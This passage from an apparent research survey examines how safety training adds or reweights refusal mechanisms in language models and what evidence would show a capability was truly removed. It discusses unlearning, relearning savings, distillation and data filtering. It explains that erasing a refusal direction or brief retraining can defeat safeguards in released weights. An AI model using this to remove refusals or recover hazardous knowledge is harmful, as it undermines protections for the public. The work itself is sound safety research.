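The improved crosscoder still found chat-only features for refusal, including one active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes. To test whether such features affect behavior, the researchers split the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ into two halves by $\Delta_j$. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the half with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap to the normal chat model's predictions near the start of the response, while adding the other half closed 6%.

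These results suggest that fine-tuning added refusal features, but Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. One reason is that both models share a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature. Suppose both models have a direction for declining, but the base model uses it on confusing questions and the chat model uses it on dangerous ones. A single strength can't fit both patterns, so the crosscoder may need two features, and the chat model's feature will look new. A gate changes when a direction becomes active, which is the kind of change crosscoders are least informative about.

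Moving a direction from one model to another is a more direct test because it shows whether the direction still has an effect. Du and colleagues compared the effects of a chat model's own refusal direction with those of its base model's. The table shows the chat models' refusal scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Chat model and prompts | No intervention | Chat direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
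| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, harmless, direction added | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmless, direction added | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, harmful, direction erased | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful, direction erased | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

In Qwen, erasing the base direction stopped most refusals, almost as many as erasing the chat model's own direction did. Du and colleagues describe the base directions as unsuccessful in both models, but that is fair only for Gemma. The Qwen chat model therefore seems to depend on something close to the base direction, while the Gemma chat model depends on a different one. The failed transfer in Gemma could also mean that the base direction was a poor estimate.

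### Functions

Under the input-output criterion, a learned gate counts as new if it makes the model's responses depend on its input in a new way, however the model computes them. For refusal, the answer depends on how researchers prompt the base model. Some base models often refuse in a simple dialogue format. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) states that base models don't refuse, but its base-model comparison uses a prompt designed to elicit only helpful responses.

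A variant of the earlier gate example shows how two models with the same final behavior can have different histories. The answer logit is still 4, but the refusal logit now depends on a gain $g$, which sets how strongly the harm signal $h$ affects refusal:

$$r_g(h) = 1 + g\,\sigma\big(10(h - 0.5)\big).$$

In one base model, the gain is 0, so recognizing harm has no effect on refusal. In another, the gain is 0.5. Safety training raises it to 6 in both.

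| Gain | Refuses a harmless request ($h = 0.1$) | Refuses a harmful request ($h = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 94.7% |

Training added a connection to the model that started with a gain of 0 and strengthened an existing one in the model that started at 0.5, but no test of their responses could tell the finished models apart, because they respond identically to every request. Even before training, distinguishing 4.7% from 7.5% reliably would take roughly 1,100 responses from each model. Measuring the logit directly would be easier, because raising $h$ from 0.1 to 0.9 inside the network raises the refusal logit by 0.48 in the model with a gain of 0.5 and doesn't change it in the other.

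A real network would rarely have a gain of exactly zero, because all its components write to the same residual stream and later components read from it. Whether a base model has the connection therefore depends on how small a gain has to be to count as zero. One reasonable cutoff would be the effect that unrelated directions of the same size have on refusal. If the harm signal in the base model has no more effect than they do, it would be fair to call the connection found after fine-tuning new.

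### Dependence on old parts

Frank describes the gate head as a trigger that can't produce a refusal without later components. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini received requests in a substitution cipher, and an automated count found no refusals among 120 responses. Inserting the gate head's activation from the plain-text version of each request produced 58 refusals, so the rest of the refusal mechanism still worked once it received the gate head's signal. In Qwen3-8B, the same method produced no refusals even with ten heads, although that model rarely refused the plain-text versions either.

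*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* provides similar evidence about the later MLPs. Altering earlier attention layers in Qwen3-8B raised the number of harmless requests it refused from 11 to 39, and restoring the normal output of later MLPs lowered it to 14. In a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters, the number rose from 14 to 58, then fell to 16. But both studies intervened in finished chat models, so they show which parts the gate depends on, not whether those parts existed before fine-tuning.

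Copying weights into an earlier version of the model can help answer that. Unlike in activation patching, the copied part has to compute its activations from whatever the earlier model supplies. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested this on a task unrelated to refusal, copying one attention head from a later training checkpoint into an earlier one. The copy closed part of the gap between the two checkpoints in preference for the right answer: 35% in a model with 160 million parameters, 68% in one with 410 million and 41% in one with 1 billion. The earlier models could evidently supply much of what the head needed, and the remaining gap may be due to other parts that had also changed.

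For refusal, the MLP transplants by Zong and colleagues suggest that the original model's attention layers could already support much of the behavior. But that model had itself been fine-tuned, so the parts it supplied may not all have come from pretraining. A transplant can also fail because the copied part depends on other parts that changed with it during training, so failure doesn't show that the copied part is unimportant.

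A circuit's dependence on old parts is a poor reason to deny that it is new. In an induction circuit, the second head is useless without the first, and every transformer layer after the first depends on earlier ones. If a new circuit had to be independent of everything learned before it, almost nothing a model learns after the start of pretraining would qualify.

### Size

*Matryoshka attribution* gives one estimate of the gate's size. Returning 2% of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model, or 1% in an 8-billion-parameter one, to their values in the base model removed refusal and largely preserved general capabilities. Although these percentages are small, 1% of 8 billion is 80 million weights, nearly as many as in each of the story-writing models that Jain and colleagues trained. The method looks for a set of weights that is enough to remove refusal, so other weights may also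 contribute to refusal.

The adjustment's apparent size also depends on the unit used to measure it, ranging from a single direction to ten heads in Phi-4-mini or 67 in OLMo-3. None of these measurements provides a cutoff above which an adjustment counts as a circuit.

Training can also shrink a circuit while barely changing the model's behavior. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained small additions to a model's weights so that it could reproduce its original outputs through fewer and fewer connections. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the best one that a standard search found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. On a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, the circuit needed 24 heads instead of 61. A small circuit may therefore reflect how training arranged the computation. Counting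 connections also ignores how much computation happens inside each MLP.

### Rewriting and reweighting

Wang, Yang and colleagues formally distinguish two kinds of change, rewriting and reweighting. In their formula, the model's internal state $\phi$ affects a behavior through its position in a subspace $U$, a gain $\beta$ and a threshold $\tau$. A change that moves $U$ is rewriting, and one that alters only the typical positions, the gain or the threshold is reweighting.

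The formula is a local approximation. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 equals $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. Near a reference state $\phi^*$, Wang, Yang and colleagues approximate $g$ with a straight line:

$$g(\phi) \approx g(\phi^*) + w^\top(\phi - \phi^*).$$

If nearly all of $w$ lies in the subspace, then $\beta = U^\top w$, and the constant terms make up $\tau$. The possible error grows with the part of $w$ outside the subspace, the curvature of $g$, and the distance from $\phi^*$.

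To estimate $U$, they trained a classifier to select MLP neurons that predict the behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B it selected 26 for repetition and 92 for agreeing with the user. They then kept the dimensions that account for 90% of the variation among these neurons, and compared the subspaces before and after training with

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\big\|U_{\text{before}}^\top U_{\text{after}}\big\|_F^2,$$

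where $r$ is the number of dimensions compared and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. $S$ is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

They also calculated retention, which compares how well the old and new subspaces separate examples with the behavior from examples without it in the trained model. A retention of 1 means the old subspace still separates them as well as the new one. Each range in the table covers one run that trained the model to show more of the behavior and one that trained it to show less.

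| Training | Overlap, repetition | Overlap, agreement | Retention, repetition | Retention, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.69–0.71 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81–0.97 |
| DPO | 0.92–0.96 | 0.94 | 1.05–1.10 | 1.00 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.81–0.89 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite and that reward optimization mainly reweights. DPO after SFT did not move the subspace back. The overlaps support this contrast, but the retention results weaken it. They interpret retention near 1 to mean that the base model's subspace still explains the behavior well, and only a much lower value to mean that the behavior has moved. After three of the four SFT runs, the old subspace still worked nearly as well as the new one.

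DPO may also have preserved the subspace because it changed the models' behavior less. The study reports two behavior scores for each run. The scores of models trained in opposite directions differed by less than 0.04 in every case after DPO, whereas three of the four differences exceeded 0.3 after SFT. If a model trained to repeat itself more scores almost the same as one trained to repeat itself less, at least one of the runs had little of its intended effect. A fairer comparison would match the training methods by how much they change behavior before comparing the subspaces.

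The controlled experiments are also narrow in scope, covering two behaviors in one model, neither of which is refusal. The only reward optimization they include is DPO. The estimates of occupancy and gain varied more across conditions than the overlaps did. Wang, Yang and colleagues also say that geometry alone doesn't prove what caused the rest of the change in behavior.

In their scheme, a refusal gate could count as either reweighting or rewriting, depending on where a researcher measures it. In the layers where the model recognizes harm, the relevant dimension may already exist, so a stronger effect on refusal would count as reweighting. At the token just before the answer, the low similarity between OLMo-3's two directions looks like rewriting.

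Another difficulty is that, in the gain example, the label depends on the small difference between starting gains of 0 and 0.5 rather than on the much larger increase to 6. If the gain starts at 0, refusal doesn't depend on the harm signal, so a subspace chosen for its connection with refusal need not include that signal. Training has to add it to the subspace, which counts as rewriting. If the gain starts at 0.5, the signal is already in the subspace, so raising the gain to 6 counts as reweighting.

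A straight line also fits a gate with a threshold poorly. In the example's trained model, the refusal logit rises about 14 times as steeply at $h = 0.5$ as at $h = 0.1$. A researcher who used more borderline requests after training than before could therefore measure a higher gain even if the gate hadn't changed.

### New circuit, reweighting or a description by parts

The argument for calling the gate a new circuit is that it adds a missing connection, since a model can be able to recognize harm and write refusals without the recognition leading to a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson describes the gate in OLMo-3 as newly built, and Wang, Hu and colleagues use the term "new circuit" for what they found in arithmetic. If this view is right about refusal in general, base models should have no working connection for training to strengthen. The 2024 erasing experiments are evidence against this for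 Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, while the LLaMA 1 results fit it better.

Arditi and colleagues think safety training repurposes an existing direction, which is closer to reuse. This isn't quite reweighting, because connecting an old representation to a new use is more than strengthening it. The conclusion about Qwen and Gemma from the 2024 experiments is closer to reweighting.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, offer broader support for reuse. Any weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with its own strength. They found that instruction tuning and training on long reasoning examples scaled most of the strengths by nearly the same factor and rotated the input and output directions together. They infer that post-training relies on structure from pretraining. But their result describes whole matrices,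 and they treat fluctuations in the weakest pairs as negligible. A gate could lie in those pairs, since Jain and colleagues found that safety training writes mostly into directions that a layer had used little.

If training only reweighted refusal, the base model's refusal direction should still control refusals in the chat model. In Du and colleagues' erasing experiments, this largely holds for Qwen 1.5 but not for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's base model already had a direction that controlled its refusals, but its chat model seems to rely on a different one, so neither "new" nor "reweighted" describes the change well.

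A description by parts would treat recognition, the connection to refusal and the wording of the response separately. None of these studies proposes replacing the binary with such a description, although Frank recommends that audits test detection, routing and output separately, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asks whether researchers should define circuits as fuzzy and variable across inputs. For Gemma, the description would be that the base model could already refuse and that training changed which direction controls refusal. For the example model whose gain rose from 0.5 to 6, the description would include both numbers, and readers could decide how small a starting gain counts as none.

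One objection is that researchers could divide any behavior into old and new parts, so the description would never settle whether a circuit is new. Another is that the parts may not be separable. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that recognizing harm is separable from refusing, but the separation is less complete in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing refusal also affected moral judgments. Unstable circuit discovery is a problem for this approach too, because researchers still have to find the parts.

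Describing a learned gate part by part fits the evidence better than calling the whole gate new or old, because some parts seem to predate fine-tuning and others seem to come from it, in proportions that vary between models. It also makes the disagreement easier to test. Researchers can measure how strongly a change in the harm signal affects refusal before and after training, using the same prompts and token position, and repeat the measurement on resampled prompts to see how much it varies. They can then test whether the direction that carries the effect in one model has the same effect in the other. These results would show what training changed, even if researchers still disagreed about what counts as a new circuit.

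## What must be shown before a behavior can be called removed?

Describing a learned gate part by part shows what fine-tuning changed, but not whether the model has lost the capability the gate controls. Training can build a new mechanism and leave an old capability intact, or destroy a capability without building anything. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Capability intact | Capability lost |
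|---|---|---|
| Training built a new mechanism | A password-locked model, which has a new lock and its full ability | The compiled letter counter at the highest learning rate, which learned to count b's and lost its old counter |
| Training reweighted an old mechanism | Qwen 1.5, where safety training seems mostly to have strengthened refusals that the base model already gave | A pathway that training turns down until the unused weights behind it fade (invented) |

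In the invented case, training weakens the pathway a model uses to recall a fact, so the fact no longer affects the output. Many training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, and nothing now counteracts that shrinkage in the weights that store the fact. After enough further training the fact is gone, although the model has gained no new connection.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). During pretraining, they confined most of what a small model learned about biology to one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer, then set those weights to zero. Afterwards, the model needed as much training to relearn biology as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. So whether a circuit is new and whether a capability is gone are separate questions that need separate evidence.

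### Four claims about a missing behavior

A developer who reports that a model no longer shows some behavior could mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the behavior doesn't appear in ordinary tests. Supporting it requires prompts that resemble normal use, and enough of them to detect rare failures. If a behavior appears in none of 300 independent test prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 occurrences in a million similar requests.

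A stronger claim is that the behavior doesn't appear under varied prompting. To support it, testers have to reword the questions, translate them, change the format, and try prompts designed to get around the training. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) points out that an empty answer to the original question doesn't show that the model has lost the fact, because it might still answer a reworded one. Its experiments therefore included paraphrased questions and different generation settings, and the supposedly forgotten answers stayed rare. Questions about neighboring subjects are also worth testing, because *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) argues that a model's concepts are connected closely enough for related prompts to reactivate facts it seemed to have forgotten.

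A model can also pass such tests by becoming unresponsive. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), more aggressive unlearning made models less likely to recover the right answer in a second turn of conversation. But the models also almost stopped changing their answers under some follow-up prompts, which the study interprets as rigidity rather than deeper removal. Testers can check for this by including questions on which the model should change its answer when corrected.

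The third claim is that brief further training doesn't bring the behavior back. This claim means little unless the developer specifies the amount of training and the data. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) tested one pass over 15 examples and three passes over 5 examples. The unlearning-quality score fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 and 6.62, and the paper calls the method stable under relearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens before calling them resistant.

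The strongest claim is that the model relearns the behavior no faster than a model that never had it. Testing this requires a model of the second kind as a control, like the one Jain and colleagues used for reverse fine-tuning in their toy models. If training has only hidden the capability, the model should usually relearn it faster than the control.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

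Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has truly removed that fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights whether the year in the training data was 1948 or 1949. Formally,

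$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ for the answer to the question. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model still contains information after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining reverses a general tendency to withhold the facts but doesn't teach the model the test facts, so any correct answers beyond guessing must come from something the model still had.

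Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts were the years of historical events and the answers to questions from general exams and on hazardous subjects. Deeb and Roger tried three kinds of unlearning. One raised the model's error on the target text, and another trained it on wrong answers. The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushed the model's activations on the target text toward a random direction. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on other questions by at most 5%.

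Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 83% of the accuracy above chance, and most of the knowledge would still be there.

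Two checks support the method. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen these facts. Its accuracy on the test facts reached at most 31.2%, only slightly better than guessing, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. In the second, they taught birth years to the first half of a model's layers and then trained only the second half to suppress them, so they knew the facts were still stored in the model. Accuracy on these facts had fallen to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

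But when a model had learned the birth years through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods, not far above what guessing would produce. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then have it unlearn them could therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

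The method can miss hidden knowledge if a model suppresses each fact separately, because undoing the suppression of one fact would not affect the others. It is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent pieces that a tester could split between retraining and testing.

A separate evaluation, which tested unlearned models with several kinds of attack, led to a similar conclusion. It found existing unlearning methods no more robust than safety fine-tuning because both mainly obscure knowledge, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Unlearning therefore seems to produce something close to a gate, even when its stated aim is removal.

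### Matching a model that never learned

The usual goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether reaching that goal would be enough. (A different Lee led the study of toxic language in GPT-2.)

Researchers pretrained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. The second, which they call the oracle, represents perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. This is a closer match than unlearning methods normally achieve, since developers don't usually have an oracle to copy.

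When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, using addition and subtraction as the skills to keep and multiplication and division as the skills to lose. Two models can therefore answer every test prompt almost identically and still differ in what they retain.

The researchers also trained a new network with random weights to imitate the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The imitation training was the same in both cases, so the fast relearning must have come from the weights that the bilingual model started with.

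This suggested a practical method using distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a network with random weights. The student learned the wanted behavior but usually picked up little of the hidden knowledge, and in some cases it relearned that knowledge almost as slowly as a model pretrained without the unwanted data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU had left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills to keep, and distilling that teacher worked less well.

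Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights the noise replaces, from none at $\alpha = 0$ to all at $\alpha = 1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower, but they also made the repair take longer. The slower relearning fits the view that the old weights carry the hidden capability, since replacing more of them left the model with less of it to build on.

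### A savings score

Psychologists have long used relearning speed to detect memories that a person can't report. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect now called savings. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes savings in animals, with conditioned responses that disappear after training and then return faster than the animal first acquired them.

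For a language model, the savings score can be defined as

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{treated}}}{n_{\text{control}}},$$

where $n_{\text{treated}}$ is the number of training steps the treated model needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and $n_{\text{control}}$ is the number needed by a model that never had the capability. In an invented example, a treated model needs 50 steps and the control needs 1,000, so $S = 1 - 50/1000 = 0.95$. The treated model has saved 95% of the work. A score of 0 means that it learns no faster than the control, and a negative score means that it learns more slowly. Tokens of training text can replace steps as long as both models use the same unit.

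Several recent experiments provide the numbers needed to calculate the score. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and measured how long each took to match an ordinary model's prediction error on biology articles. Their strict control was a model never trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used models with 1.8 billion parameters to compare RMU with two ways of filtering pretraining data. One dropped whole documents, and the other removed individual tokens about the unwanted subject.

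In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the documents with the most medical content out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The last row of the table is for their largest model, which has about one billion parameters.

| Treated model | Control | Training needed, treated against control | Savings score |
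|---|---|---|---|
| Biology unlearned with RMU (Shilov and colleagues) | Strict filtering | 50 against 350 steps | 0.86 |
| Biology weights set to zero (Shilov and colleagues) | Strict filtering | 350 against 350 steps | 0 |
| RMU (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) | Document filtering | 1.5 times fewer tokens | 0.33 |
| RMU (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) | Token removal | 13 times fewer tokens | 0.92 |
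| Medical text filtered and suppressed (Glarou and Jaggi) | Document filtering | 20.4 times more tokens | −19.4 |

The third and fourth rows describe the same kind of unlearned model, but the score is 0.33 with one control and 0.92 with the other. Filtering by document leaves in any passages about the unwanted subject in documents about something else, so that control has learned some of what it was supposed to lack. An imperfect control relearns quickly, which makes the unlearned model seem to have lost more knowledge than it has. A savings score is therefore uninformative unless the developer describes the control.

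Unequal starting points can also distort the score. If the treated model still answers 40% of the questions correctly and the control answers 25%, the treated model has less far to go to reach 60%, even if both improve at the same rate. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), the initial gap between the two models was larger than the raw savings estimate, so the paper used regression to estimate the savings for facts on which the treated model had no initial advantage. These estimates remained positive, though some may rely on extrapolation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used a simpler method, saving many checkpoints from each unlearning run and comparing those with nearly equal accuracy on the target questions.

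The negative score, −19.4, means that Glarou and Jaggi's training made medical text harder to learn. It doesn't mean that they removed 20 times as much knowledge, because a model can't know less about medicine than one that was never taught any.

The same effect could hide a surviving capability. Suppose a model still has some facts and would normally recover them in 50 steps, but its treatment also makes learning 20 times slower. It would need 1,000 steps, the same as the control in the earlier example, and its savings score would be 0. A score near zero is good evidence of removal only if the treated model learns unrelated material at a normal speed. Deeb and Roger raise this problem with relearning time in general. They applied their test to a model trained to resist fine-tuning, and after trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as from the original model.

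### Could related knowledge explain fast relearning?

A model that has lost all its virology might relearn it quickly because it retains general biology, just as a German speaker will learn Dutch quickly without ever having known it. Fast relearning would then show only that the model has useful background knowledge.

A matched control model addresses this objection. It should have the same design, size, general training, and related knowledge as the treated model, and lack only the capability in question. Background knowledge then helps both models equally, so any remaining difference must come from something else.

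In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with speech recognition models. They trained models on German, then switched them abruptly to French. After about 4,000 steps of French, the models' recognition of German was barely better than with scrambled audio. When later retrained on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French.

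English is related to German, so a second control learned English first and then French. The models that had once known German still needed 12.8% fewer steps than this control, which lowered the savings score only from 0.14 to 0.13. Knowing a related language therefore explains little of the advantage. When the researchers exchanged layers between models that had once known German and models that had learned only French, exchanging the earliest layers shrank the advantage most, so those layers probably hold much of what survived.

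The biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues allows a similar check. Besides the strict control, they trained a second control model without the biology articles but with those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed 325 steps to learn biology, against 350 for the strict control. Related knowledge accounts for at most those 25 fewer steps, and part of the difference may come from biology that appeared in the other articles. The model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps, a much larger reduction than related knowledge can explain.

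As with the letter counters, fast relearning doesn't show what survived, even with a matched control. The speech models kept traces of German mainly in layers that process sound before later layers distinguish phonemes, so it would go too far to say that they retained knowledge of German.

The larger practical problem is that a matched control for a commercial model would require a second pretraining run. Deeb and Roger's method avoids this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, but it only works where such facts exist. A developer could also pretrain smaller pairs of models and hope the results carry over, although savings seem to vary with scale and method.

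### What the different approaches achieve and cost

Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to make a model that never had a capability. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In one version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and restored those it classified as harmless.

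The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.4% of those in the last stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. To measure hazardous knowledge, they used a public benchmark without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Removing these questions mattered because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full benchmark, well above chance.

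The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that other developers' safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. They also found that fine-tuning their models on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

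Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the two methods complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without learning particular facts. Earlier attempts to filter toxic text from pretraining data produced mixed results, and some of the models became easier to manipulate.

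The table compares filtering with the alternatives.

| Approach | Relearning compared with a model never taught the subject | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning in a finished model | Much faster in most tests | Little computation and few labeled examples, but some damage to other abilities |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Nearly as slow in the best language and arithmetic tests | Far more computation than unlearning alone |
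| Filtering before pretraining | The same, apart from whatever the filter missed | A new pretraining run, and the loss of some useful text |
| Confining knowledge to certain weights, then deleting them | As slow as strict filtering in one small model | About 5% more computation, and a decision before pretraining |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 3 to 20 times slower than filtering alone | Additional training steps, and worse performance in neighboring subjects |

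The computation that distillation needs depends on how much of the old model the developer destroys. In the synthetic tests, Lee and colleagues matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would need, and had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. With Gemma 2 2B, an existing model from Google, distillation made hazardous knowledge slower to return but lowered scores on general exam questions by 4.88%, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. The researchers attribute this weaker result to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining.

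The benefit of suppression grew with model size in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. Relearning medicine took 3 times as much training after suppression as after filtering in the smallest model, and 20 times as much in the largest. But they used different settings for the largest model, pretrained each model only once, and studied medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of retraining. They also tested RMU on a model that they had already filtered, so its result at the largest size, 1.5 times the resistance of filtering, doesn't show how RMU would perform on a model that had learned medicine.

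The number of tokens needed for recovery varies greatly between studies. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with a billion parameters needed 0.1 million tokens to match an unfiltered model, while the strictly filtered model in Shilov and colleagues' study needed 92 million. O'Brien and colleagues used over 300 million and still found substantial resistance. The studies differ in subject, model size, filtering and what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical abstracts and articles, which may improve as soon as the model picks up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Saying that a model resists some number of tokens therefore means little without a control from the same experiment.

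### Hosted and released weights

Which of the four claims a developer needs to support depends on who can change the model's weights.

When a model is hosted, its weights stay on the developer's servers, so users can send prompts but can't retrain the model or erase its refusal direction. A gate can be enough in this case if it holds under varied prompting, because users have no other way to reach the hidden capability. The developer can also screen prompts and answers, watch for misuse, and repair or withdraw the model if the gate fails. Input filters reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them, so O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering pretraining data could help hosted models too.

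Developers of hosted models can acknowledge a possible danger without claiming to have removed it. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic was relying on safeguards around a capability that the model may have. This approach would be less convincing if someone stole the weights, or if the developer let customers fine-tune the model without supervision.

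Once a developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can change them. Erasing a single direction stops most refusals in many open chat models, and a little further training can undo most unlearning. Users can also remove a safeguard by accident, as Jain and colleagues warned and the test of circuit breaking with encyclopedia text showed. The developer can't repair or recall the downloaded copies. Resistance to prompts is therefore not enough to show that a behavior has been removed from a released model, and the relevant evidence comes from retraining.

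*Deep Ignorance* is an unusually detailed assessment of this kind because EleutherAI released the models it tested. The researchers tried adversarial prompts, changes to internal activations, and retraining on both relevant and unrelated text. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more of these attacks than either did alone. But no model resisted retraining combined with passages that contained the answers, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the safeguards as useful but not unbreakable. Their models were also less capable than other open models of the same size, so the assessment is an example of how to do such testing but doesn't show how safe a leading model would be.

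Several other large companies mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they measured success. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which of the four claims the companies' evidence would support.

Even the strongest claim doesn't make a released model permanently safe, because a model that never had a capability can still acquire it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of training, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Once a model's weights are released, removal protects people only as long as relearning takes more money or effort than an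 attacker can or will spend.
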